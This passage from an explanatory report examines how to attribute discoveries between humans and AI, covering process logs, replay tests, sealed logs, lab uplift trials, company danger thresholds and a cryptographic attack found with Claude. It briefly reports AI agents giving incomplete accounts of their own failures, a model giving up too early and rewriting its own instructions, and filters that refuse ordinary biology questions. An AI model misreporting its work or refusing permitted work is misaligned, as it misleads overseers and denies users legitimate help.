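The third round, in October, kept the 24-hour limit and again allowed no human help. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system called Siege solved three and submitted nothing for five of the others. A mathematician might reasonably prefer a system that leaves five problems unanswered to one that submits five wrong proofs, but would need more than the score to tell them apart.

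### A minimum log

The table below lists the minimum a process log would need. It is a synthesis based on the gaps in the proposals above, and no journal or professional body has adopted it.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Problem choice and prior information | Why people chose the problem, which papers, hints and rumors they knew about, and how long they expected it to take without AI |
| Prompts and outputs | The full text with times, including searches, tool calls and files opened |
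| Model version | The exact version and settings, the time of any change, and whether the public had access |
| Compute | Tokens, cost, running time and number of agents |
| Human interventions | Every message, selection or change of resources, and its purpose |
| Abandoned branches | Approaches that failed, and whether a person or the system stopped them |
| Problems attempted | Every problem tried in the same effort, solved or not |

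Before they see the answer, researchers should log how long they expect the problem to take without AI, because they can't estimate this fairly afterward. These forecasts may be inaccurate, since the programmers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected their own work. But if a research group made 50 such forecasts and later solved some of the problems without AI, others could check how accurate its forecasts tended to be.

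Researchers should also note the purpose of each intervention when they make it. "Restarted after a crash", "told it to keep going" and "suggested using a smooth force" are all human interventions, but only the last contains mathematics. If they write the note a week later, knowing that the smooth force worked, they may remember a casual suggestion as a deliberate plan.

A record of the files that an AI system opened would help with disputes about whether a solution drew on earlier work. In First Proof's second round, some solutions to problem 2 reused Schwartz's terminology and even his labels without citing the relevant paper. A log can show whether a system opened that paper during the run, but not whether it had learned the argument in training. Feng and colleagues ran into this limit when Aletheia solved four Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions. They searched its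 reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the solutions directly, but could not rule out that it had absorbed them indirectly.

The list of attempted problems can greatly change how impressive a result looks. In the same study, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, of which the team could definitively grade 200. Of those, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions, which left two newly solved in full and two in part. The same week of work could be reported as AI solving four open Erdős problems or as AI making new progress on 0.6% of the problems it tried.

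When OpenAI announced ten proofs in August, it said each had cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a proof. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each, the cost per proof would have been $20,000 with the failures included.

Keeping such a log would be too much work for a mathematician who asks a chatbot three questions about a lemma, so a tiered system makes more sense. Authors who used AI for routine help could write a sentence or two. Those who got an important idea or proof from it could fill in the seven fields briefly and keep the conversations in case somebody asks for them. Full logs would be for results used as evidence of what AI can do, such as a solution to a famous problem that a company attributes to its model.

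Software can do much of the recording. In Zimmer and colleagues' framework, the agent maintains a report of its experiments and a list of remaining tasks. One session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention. Researchers should still keep the raw record, since an agent's summary of its own failures may be incomplete or wrong.

A very large log also takes a long time to read. At one minute per message, one person would need about 22 years of full-time work to read the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages. The file of human interventions would be far shorter, and one person could perhaps read it in an afternoon, so researchers should store it separately with links to the surrounding messages.

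An incomplete log is still useful if its limits are clear. The repository for *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a mathematics book, contains failed approaches along with human and AI work. Its detailed ledger has 35 entries and covers only the final reviews before publication. A note explains this, so readers won't mistake the ledger for the whole history of the book.

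The burden also won't fall equally. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single AI policy suits every group, and that the people who write the rules may lose least when the rules are wrong. It cites a study in which AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. A log could help a student answer such an accusation, but only if it is easy to keep and the student isn't punished for an honest gap.

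### The replay test

With a complete enough log, researchers can estimate what one human input added. They restore the session to just before that input and run it many times from there, with the same model, tools and budget. They randomly assign which runs receive the input. Graders who don't know which runs received it then judge the results.

Suppose a mathematician told an AI system to look at a symmetric case, and it went on to find a proof. With the hint, 12 of 20 reruns succeed, or 60%. Without it, 3 of 20 succeed, or 15%. The estimated effect of the hint is 45 percentage points. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

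√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.136

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 27 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 18 to 72 points. The hint almost certainly helped, but 40 reruns are not enough to tell whether it helped moderately or was close to essential. Four times as many reruns would halve the margin.

The original session should not count as one of the successes. People chose to study it because it succeeded, so including it would make the hint look better than it was.

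If the reruns stop where the hint was removed, the comparison mixes the value of the hint's mathematics with the value of being told to continue. It would be better to replace "look at the symmetric case" with "keep going", so that the model is told to continue in both cases. Sumner's encouragement should be compared with no message at all, because the encouragement is the input under study.

The 45 points measure what the hint added to the AI system. They don't measure the system's uplift, which also depends on how often the mathematician could have found the proof without AI.

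DeepMind has done something similar by changing the AI system instead of the human input. Feng and colleagues took the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly and gave the same prompts to an agent called Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and about twice the computing power. Deep Think solved eight. This suggests that Aletheia's design helped, but the comparison favors Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had already solved, and it might have missed a few of them on a second attempt.

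The team also tried to repeat the conversations behind several papers, but one exchange between people and AI was "too messy to replicate exactly". This will be a common problem, because later human messages depend on earlier replies. If someone removes the second of 30 messages, the model may go in another direction and the 28 that follow may no longer make sense. A replay test works best on the last important hint, or on a session with only a few human messages. For longer conversations, researchers could have a new expert take over each rerun, but this would be much slower and more expensive.

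Some replays are too expensive to run. Rerunning a problem 40 times would cost under $500 at the average price of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof's second round. An effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would reportedly have cost a customer $15 million, so 40 reruns would cost $600 million. OpenAI could more reasonably rerun one group of agents, with and without the ideas that staff had merged from other groups.

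Reruns can also mislead people in several ways:

- **The model may be gone.** Companies retire models, and OpenAI changed versions during the Navier–Stokes run. A newer model that succeeds without the hint doesn't show that the old one would have. Companies could reduce this problem by keeping a copy of any model behind a major announcement.
- **The answer may have leaked.** Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use", because an AI system with internet access can look up a published solution. Researchers can block the internet or use a saved copy from before the proof, but they can't remove the solution from a model that saw it in training.
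- **The log may leave out human thinking.** A mathematician might spend six weeks with pencil and paper and then type "look at the symmetric case". The replay would measure how much those words helped the model, but not the six weeks it took to think of them.
- **The original success may have been very lucky.** If a session had a 1% chance of succeeding even with the hint, there is an 82% chance that all 20 reruns with the hint will fail. The test would then show no effect, whether the hint had made success ten times as likely or made no difference.

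A replay test is therefore most informative soon after the discovery, while the model still exists and before the proof is public. At that point, usually only the researchers announcing the result can run it, so others will want some assurance that the log is genuine.

### Sealed logs and outside auditors

Researchers may have good reasons not to publish a log, since it may contain a colleague's unpublished idea, a student's embarrassing mistake or private remarks about a rival. Even unpublished conversations can raise privacy concerns. For First Proof's second round, the organizers asked contributors to discuss their problems with AI only through a service that kept no data, because a company that retained the conversations might have learned the answers.

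Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they organize thousands of agents. This is a fair reason to withhold some prompts, but not to withhold how many problems were attempted or how often staff intervened. A competitor could learn very little about how to build a model from knowing that it failed on 290 of 300 problems.

In biology or cybersecurity, a log might contain instructions that someone could use to hurt people. Researchers could publish an index with the time, type and purpose of each step, and share the full log only with people who have a reason to see it.

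They can commit to the restricted part by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard program turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the same one. If a company posts the hash of its log on the day it announces a theorem and shows the log to a journal a year later, the journal can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the log in between. Researchers can also hash each entry separately, so they can reveal a few entries and keep the rest private.

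DeepMind used a simpler method in February. It lacked internal permission to publish its First Proof solutions before the answers came out, so it emailed them to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. An organizer later confirmed that the solutions had existed before the deadline. Sealing a record also preserves any mistakes in it, and in this case the team had mislabeled one file and left out another.

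Researchers should also use an outside time-stamping service to record when they seal their files. If the only evidence for the date is their own computer clock, they could have sealed a file after seeing the results. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, provides fingerprints for its sealed plans and makes most of the files available on request. Its researchers withheld one file because it contained a private network address, and they marked the sealing time of another as unverified.

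A seal also doesn't guarantee that a file matches its description. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) sealed four lists of predictions on September 1, 2026. In October an audit found that none of the four came from exactly the method tested in the published benchmark. The researchers reported this and sealed a new list made with the right method. The seals kept anyone from quietly replacing the old lists, but it took an audit to find the mismatch.

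The most serious weakness is that a sealed log can be incomplete. Someone could run 300 sessions, seal each one, and report only the three that succeeded. Registering every session publicly before it starts would prevent this, much as medical researchers register trials in advance. Someone could also get a hint from a second chatbot on a phone and type it in as their own idea without leaving a trace in the log, just as a participant in a control group can secretly use AI.

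Independent auditors could catch some of these omissions. An auditor would read the full log under a confidentiality agreement and publish answers to a few fixed questions: how many problems people tried, how often they intervened, how many of those interventions contained mathematics, and whether the model changed during the work. OpenAI's offer to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge was similar, but an auditor should not be a party to the dispute.

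Auditors could check for missing sessions by comparing the log with the bill. In First Proof's second round, the costs for three of the four systems came from the model providers' bills. If a provider charged a research group for 100 million tokens but the group's log contains only 70 million, the group would need to explain the other 30 million. This check works well when a university team buys access from a company, but it is less useful when a company runs its own model, because the company keeps both the log and the usage records, and an auditor would need access to its internal systems.

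## What does hidden collaboration mean for tracking weapons and cyber research?

A company that holds the only records of how people worked with its model often also decides whether that model has become dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make these decisions under voluntary safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. Giving an AI system too much credit for a theorem deprives some mathematicians of recognition they deserved, but the same mistake about a pathogen or a cyberattack could lead a company to guard against the wrong people.

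### Novices, experts and AI systems on their own

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known, potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic imagines a team with, for example, millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from top programs. Without AI, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop such a weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could do the whole job with the model instead of the specialist.

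Anthropic measures each model's uplift against a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small gains add up unnoticed. But nobody can run a trial in that world, because researchers can take newer models away from a control group but can't remove what its members have already learned from them.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that before May 2026 the CB-2 threshold focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification. Even so, the change affects what evaluators have to measure. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success alone, 20% with the model and 60% with a top specialist. The model quadruples the team's chances, a large uplift, but it is still a poor substitute for the specialist.

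In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the lower threshold for biology and chemistry also concerns novices. A model has "High" capability if it gives them meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly concern what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

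The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets uplift thresholds for both weapons and cyber. The threshold for biological, chemical and similar weapons covers uplift to people with low to medium resources, and the cyber threshold covers help with high-impact attacks. Both apply only if the uplift adds expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company reports cyber tests when it releases a model.

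| Threshold | Whose ability matters | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Novices | Novices with and without the model |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Well-funded teams that lack a top specialist | Teams with the model and teams with a specialist |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices | Novices with and without the model |
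| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts, or the AI system alone | Experts with and without the model, or the model by itself |
| OpenAI, cyber, High and Critical | Mostly the AI system alone | The model by itself |
| Google DeepMind, biology, chemistry and cyber | People who might attack | Such people with and without the model, plus an estimate of the harm |

An announcement that an expert and a model achieved something together provides none of the comparisons in the last column. Readers still have to guess how well experts would do without AI, how well novices would do with it, and how well the AI would do alone.

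### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about novices in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research group, ran this randomized trial in the summer of 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

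All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in addition to the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Four of the 76 later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The researchers used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the trial measured what the models could do for people who had got past those filters.

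The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

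Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly have been as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate survey of biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but it doesn't show that AI doesn't help novices.

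The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy because people who drop out of one group may differ from people who drop out of the other. The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

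The researchers split the four tasks after the pipetting test into 22 steps. More people completed each step with AI than without it, except for the last step of DNA assembly. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis in which they pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, a tenfold increase was very unlikely with the models of mid-2025, which are now far out of date.

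The trial also excluded some of the hardest parts of making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Participants practiced separate skills and never had to combine them into one project.

The researchers kept chat logs and search histories, so they could look for reasons for the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but because of these errors, they were right only about as often as everyone else. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

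A novice often can't recognize a wrong answer. If the participants had been trained biologists, they might have corrected the sequences without much thought, and a paper on the result might never have mentioned the corrections. An outsider who saw only the finished DNA would then have credited the model with an ability it lacked.

### Why expert teams are harder to test

METR, which worked on the trial with Active Site, published lessons from it. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, but time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and companies released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

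METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmark tests used between them give the right answers. This works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not for releases that nobody can take back. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters take months to develop.

The trial covered only novices using established techniques, with about 75 people in each group. METR expects trials with expert teams on new designs to be much harder, partly because experts are harder to recruit. A CB-2 trial of the same size would need 75 teams with the model and 75 teams that each had a world-leading specialist. If only 300 such specialists exist, the researchers would have to recruit a quarter of them and probably persuade them to spend weeks on a problem they had good reasons to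 avoid.

Scoring is also harder because a new design has no reference sequence to check against, as the assembled DNA in the novice trial did, and a responsible researcher can't build a new weapon to test it. Graders have to judge plans on paper, or evaluators have to choose a harmless stand-in and hope that skill at it predicts skill at the real thing. Even the stand-in needs stricter oversight than pipetting dye, because a method that works on a harmless organism may also work on a dangerous one.

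METR adds that trials can underestimate real-world ability, because participants may lack practice with the model and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

### One researcher, 60 hours and HAWK

Without such trials, evaluators have to learn what they can from individual successes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a striking example from security research. The model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for checking that a message comes from its sender). HAWK's designers had built it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had already reviewed it in two rounds over two years.

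Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so halving it cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. An attack that had required 2¹²⁸ steps would need roughly 2⁶⁴. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Several copies of Mythos worked together, using mathematical software and the published literature. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The work, including verification, took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

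Anthropic writes that human input was mostly "limited to project management", such as advising Mythos on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking them. In the same announcement, it writes that Mythos "was able to improve the best-known attack", that it worked "semi-autonomously", and that a researcher "worked together with Claude". Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) uses the milder verb "helps". These descriptions could all be true, but they would lead readers to very different estimates of how much a cryptographer is still needed.

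The uplift for this researcher was probably close to the whole attack. It's hard to believe that someone from outside the specialty would have broken HAWK alone in a week, when specialists had missed the weakness for two years. The uplift for a specialist is much less clear. Earlier published work had proved that a certain kind of structure would permit an attack but left open whether anyone could find it in HAWK, so a specialist already had a well-defined question to pursue. Nobody reports how many hours the reviewers spent on that question during those two years, and it could have been ten or two thousand.

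The case also provides little evidence about novices. Someone who knows theoretical computer science can tell when an agent has lost track of its ideas and can suggest suitable software for a calculation. Anthropic describes this kind of help as management, and it may well have contained no new cryptography, but a person with no mathematical training might still have been unable to give it.

Anthropic disclosed more about its other result that day, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It published several of the researcher's messages, typing errors included, and the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the key idea. Claude at first dismissed the task as impossible. After the researcher remarked that models tend to give up on it too easily, Claude rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. The researcher then proposed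 a harder target and sent three more substantive messages over the next three days, all essentially demanding something difficult enough to publish.

None of those messages contained any cryptography, but one stopped Claude from switching to another cipher, and without them there might have been no result. Readers can judge how much the messages mattered because they can see the wording, but for HAWK they have only Anthropic's summary. The AES messages are also a doubtful guide to what happened with HAWK, because the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality".

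Humans also checked the work, and the effort this took differed greatly between the two cases. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so Mythos could demonstrate to the researcher that it worked, and even a novice could have verified it by running it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which a novice might never have known whether to believe.

An evaluator who wanted to use HAWK as evidence about dangerous abilities would still need several things:

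- **The researcher's messages, with times.** The most important are any sent between the moment one agent rejected the key idea and the moment another revived it.
- **The other attempts.** Anthropic says that it later broadened the search and improved attacks on several other algorithms, some only slightly. It doesn't say how many algorithms resisted, or whether earlier runs on HAWK had failed.
- **Runs with other operators.** Evaluators could compare a novice, a computer scientist, a specialist and no operator at all.
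- **Specialists without the model.** They would need the same time and the same reading list.

The runs with other operators would cost $8 million, assuming twenty runs for each of the four kinds at $100,000 a run. That is about four times as much as the novice trial. Evaluators would also need a target other than HAWK, since the attack on it is now public.

### Two ways to misjudge the danger

The table gives invented success rates for a dangerous task under two assumptions about who does the important work.

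| | Expert steering matters most | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0% | 0% |
| Novice with AI | 3% | 50% |
| Expert alone | 20% | 5% |
| Expert with AI | 60% | 60% |

Suppose a company announces that an expert working with a model has succeeded at this task. The announcement fits both columns equally well, because experts with AI succeed 60% of the time in each.

If the first column is right but readers credit the AI with everything, they will expect a novice with the same model to do about as well as the expert did, and so overstate the danger from novices by a factor of 20. The company might then restrict the model so heavily that it refuses ordinary questions from biologists, a problem METR also worries about. It might also pay too little attention to the skilled people whom the model helps most.

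If the second column is right but readers credit the expert, they will assume that novices still lack the skill that made the difference, when half of them would succeed. This mistake seems likely when the expert is famous and describes the model as a tool. It is also the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because a company can loosen a filter that is too strict but can't withdraw instructions that somebody has already used.

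Evaluators shouldn't always assume the second column, because then every success by an expert with AI would count as evidence of a threat from novices, and the thresholds would stop distinguishing between models. A sensible response to a worrying but ambiguous success is to keep safeguards strong for a few months while running the missing comparison with novices.

The uplift to experts also differs, at 40 points in the first column and 55 in the second. An evaluator concerned with CB-2 would need to know how the expert compares with the specialist the model is supposed to replace, and neither column includes that figure.

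Commercial incentives can lead a company to overstate or understate what its model contributed. It has a reason to play down human help when advertising a theorem, and a reason to emphasize that help when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for expensive safeguards. Even honest staff may describe similar collaborations differently in the two cases.

Anthropic's statements on cyber can be hard to reconcile. In July, it wrote that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, reported "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Yet Opus 5.5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5.1, a later model than the one that attacked HAWK, on every cyber test in the report. The two statements are compatible if an attack on HAWK, a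 signature scheme that nobody uses, doesn't count as an offensive capability. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic includes in the term.

### Just below the higher threshold

Anthropic has placed its recent models between its two biology thresholds. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which means it assumes the model could significantly help a novice with a known weapon. It judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for other recent models.

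The CB-2 judgments have been close for some time. Anthropic called its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said its decision on Mythos 5.1 held "with some uncertainty". It also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That sounds much like the older wording of the threshold, which concerned help for teams with experts. Under the newer wording, a model can help such teams a great deal and stay below CB-2, as long as it doesn't replace the specialist.

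In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.

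If the participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But the graders were giving opinions about how long the work would have taken without the model, which nobody observed, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on work they knew well. Speed also matters little if the result is poor, and no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

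The exercise also has an attribution problem. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but the model may have helped experts most, or they may have written the best report anyway. Having the same team tackle a similar scenario without the model would help separate these explanations, although the team would have learned something from the first attempt.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 and thinks such decisions usually turn out well, but calls the process "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and then the company decides. Mowshowitz wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold. The results also show consistent failures, such as overestimating how new a minor variation is. Mowshowitz expects somebody to find a way around these failures eventually, and is "not convinced that this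 methodology will catch that day in advance."

This is a serious objection, because a person could supply some of the missing judgment. If a model generates twenty ideas but can't identify the new ones, an expert who can may make it far more capable in an afternoon. Tests in which participants are new to the model could miss this for months. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with people, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR could tell, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026.

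### Who should hold a dangerous log?

Detailed logs would settle many of these questions, but a log of successful weapons research would also show others how to repeat it. Paskov and colleagues note that published results of uplift trials often omit key methods for safety reasons too. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed with practitioners looked at worst-case misuse, where governments most need good evidence.

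The parts of a log that are most useful for measuring uplift can also be the most dangerous. A list of failed approaches lets evaluators calculate a success rate, but it also lets attackers skip those approaches. The record of human interventions is even more dangerous, because experts correcting a model often write down exactly the practical knowledge that a novice lacks, in plain language and at the point where it is needed. A virologist therefore should not publish that record, although a mathematician could do so to show how much steering took place.

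As with mathematics logs, counts of expert interventions are mostly safe to publish. A company can report that an expert intervened 14 times and supplied technical knowledge in five of those cases, but someone independent still has to read the original messages to confirm the count of five.

Anthropic's rules for its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, address a similar problem. The company may remove information that people could exploit to cause harm, but it promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. In a full external review, the reviewers receive a version redacted only for legal reasons, even where the material is sensitive. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company.

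Anthropic requires that review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model that reached CB-2 but not that threshold would not trigger it, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can request a review at any time. Requiring one whenever a biology decision is close would be better, since the hidden details matter most then. The rules also cover reports, not raw logs. Anthropic shares each unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which is a good check on the report, but far too many people to see a log containing a workable weapon design.

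For biology and chemistry, the log is probably safest with a small restricted team at the company and one outside body with security clearance, such as a government AI safety institute. If only the company held the log, it could lose or reinterpret the evidence that it had crossed its own threshold, but each copy beyond these two would add another chance of theft. Reviewers would read the log on the premises and publish only their counts and conclusions.

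Cyber logs usually become less dangerous with time, because people can fix software. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to government and industry partners, and published it in July with demonstration code. If a flaw affects a system that people rely on, its maintainers should be told first, and the log should stay closed until most users have installed the fix. A government that holds such a log might prefer to keep the flaw for its own spies, so the duty to tell the maintainers should not depend on its permission.

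A biological design has no such fix, and its log may have to stay closed for decades. The people best qualified to judge whether an expert's hint was decisive are also the few hundred specialists whom a CB-2 model would replace. Asking one of them to read the log helps an evaluator judge uplift more accurately, but it also shows a working design to one more person who could carry it out.

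## How can outsiders tell how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies?

When the research is about AI itself, most people qualified to judge an expert's hint are employed by the company that keeps the log or by one of its rivals. The researchers, models and records are all inside the company, and usually the results are too. Unlike a mathematician's published theorem, a better way to train a language model is a trade secret, so outsiders may never learn that somebody found one. When a new model appears some months later, they can't tell how much of the improvement came from ideas rather than extra computing power.

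Outsiders can't easily repeat the work with a public model either. Staff often use models that the company hasn't released, and Anthropic has deliberately made at least one public model worse at this kind of research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the safety report for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". Even a well-run university trial with Fable 5 could therefore underestimate how much Anthropic's own staff gain from AI.

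### Thresholds and the evidence for them

AI companies' safety frameworks require them to measure this speedup themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the rule Anthropic has used since July 2026. The company meets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if two conditions hold. Its models must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

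OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework sets the "High" threshold at a model that helps as much, relative to a 2024 baseline, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to AI progress becoming substantially faster than its historical rate.

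Outsiders can estimate the rate of progress from the test scores of released models. To work out what caused that progress, they also need to know how much computing power and how many people the company used, but companies mostly keep those figures private.

Anthropic's risk reports contain some evidence, but often only in summary form. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report relied substantially on private material, including internal tests of research skill and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

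In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would have learned that Anthropic judged the speedup to be below two, but not how close that decision was.

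METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, a METR employee giving a personal opinion, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

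### Why ten times faster can mean twice as fast

Many claims about AI and research describe a single task, such as writing code. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and waiting for them to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 5 days of coding and 50 days of everything else, so she works about 1.8 times as fast overall.

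If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table shows how much depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

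In a real example quoted in METR's note on discovery, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agent AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By the formula, that calculation had taken up only about 5% of training time.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but a researcher who can code ten times faster may run twenty experiments where she used to run only the two most promising. She will probably make more progress than the formula's 1.8 times, but much less than ten times as much, because she previously didn't think the other eighteen were worth the trouble.

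### Counting discoveries

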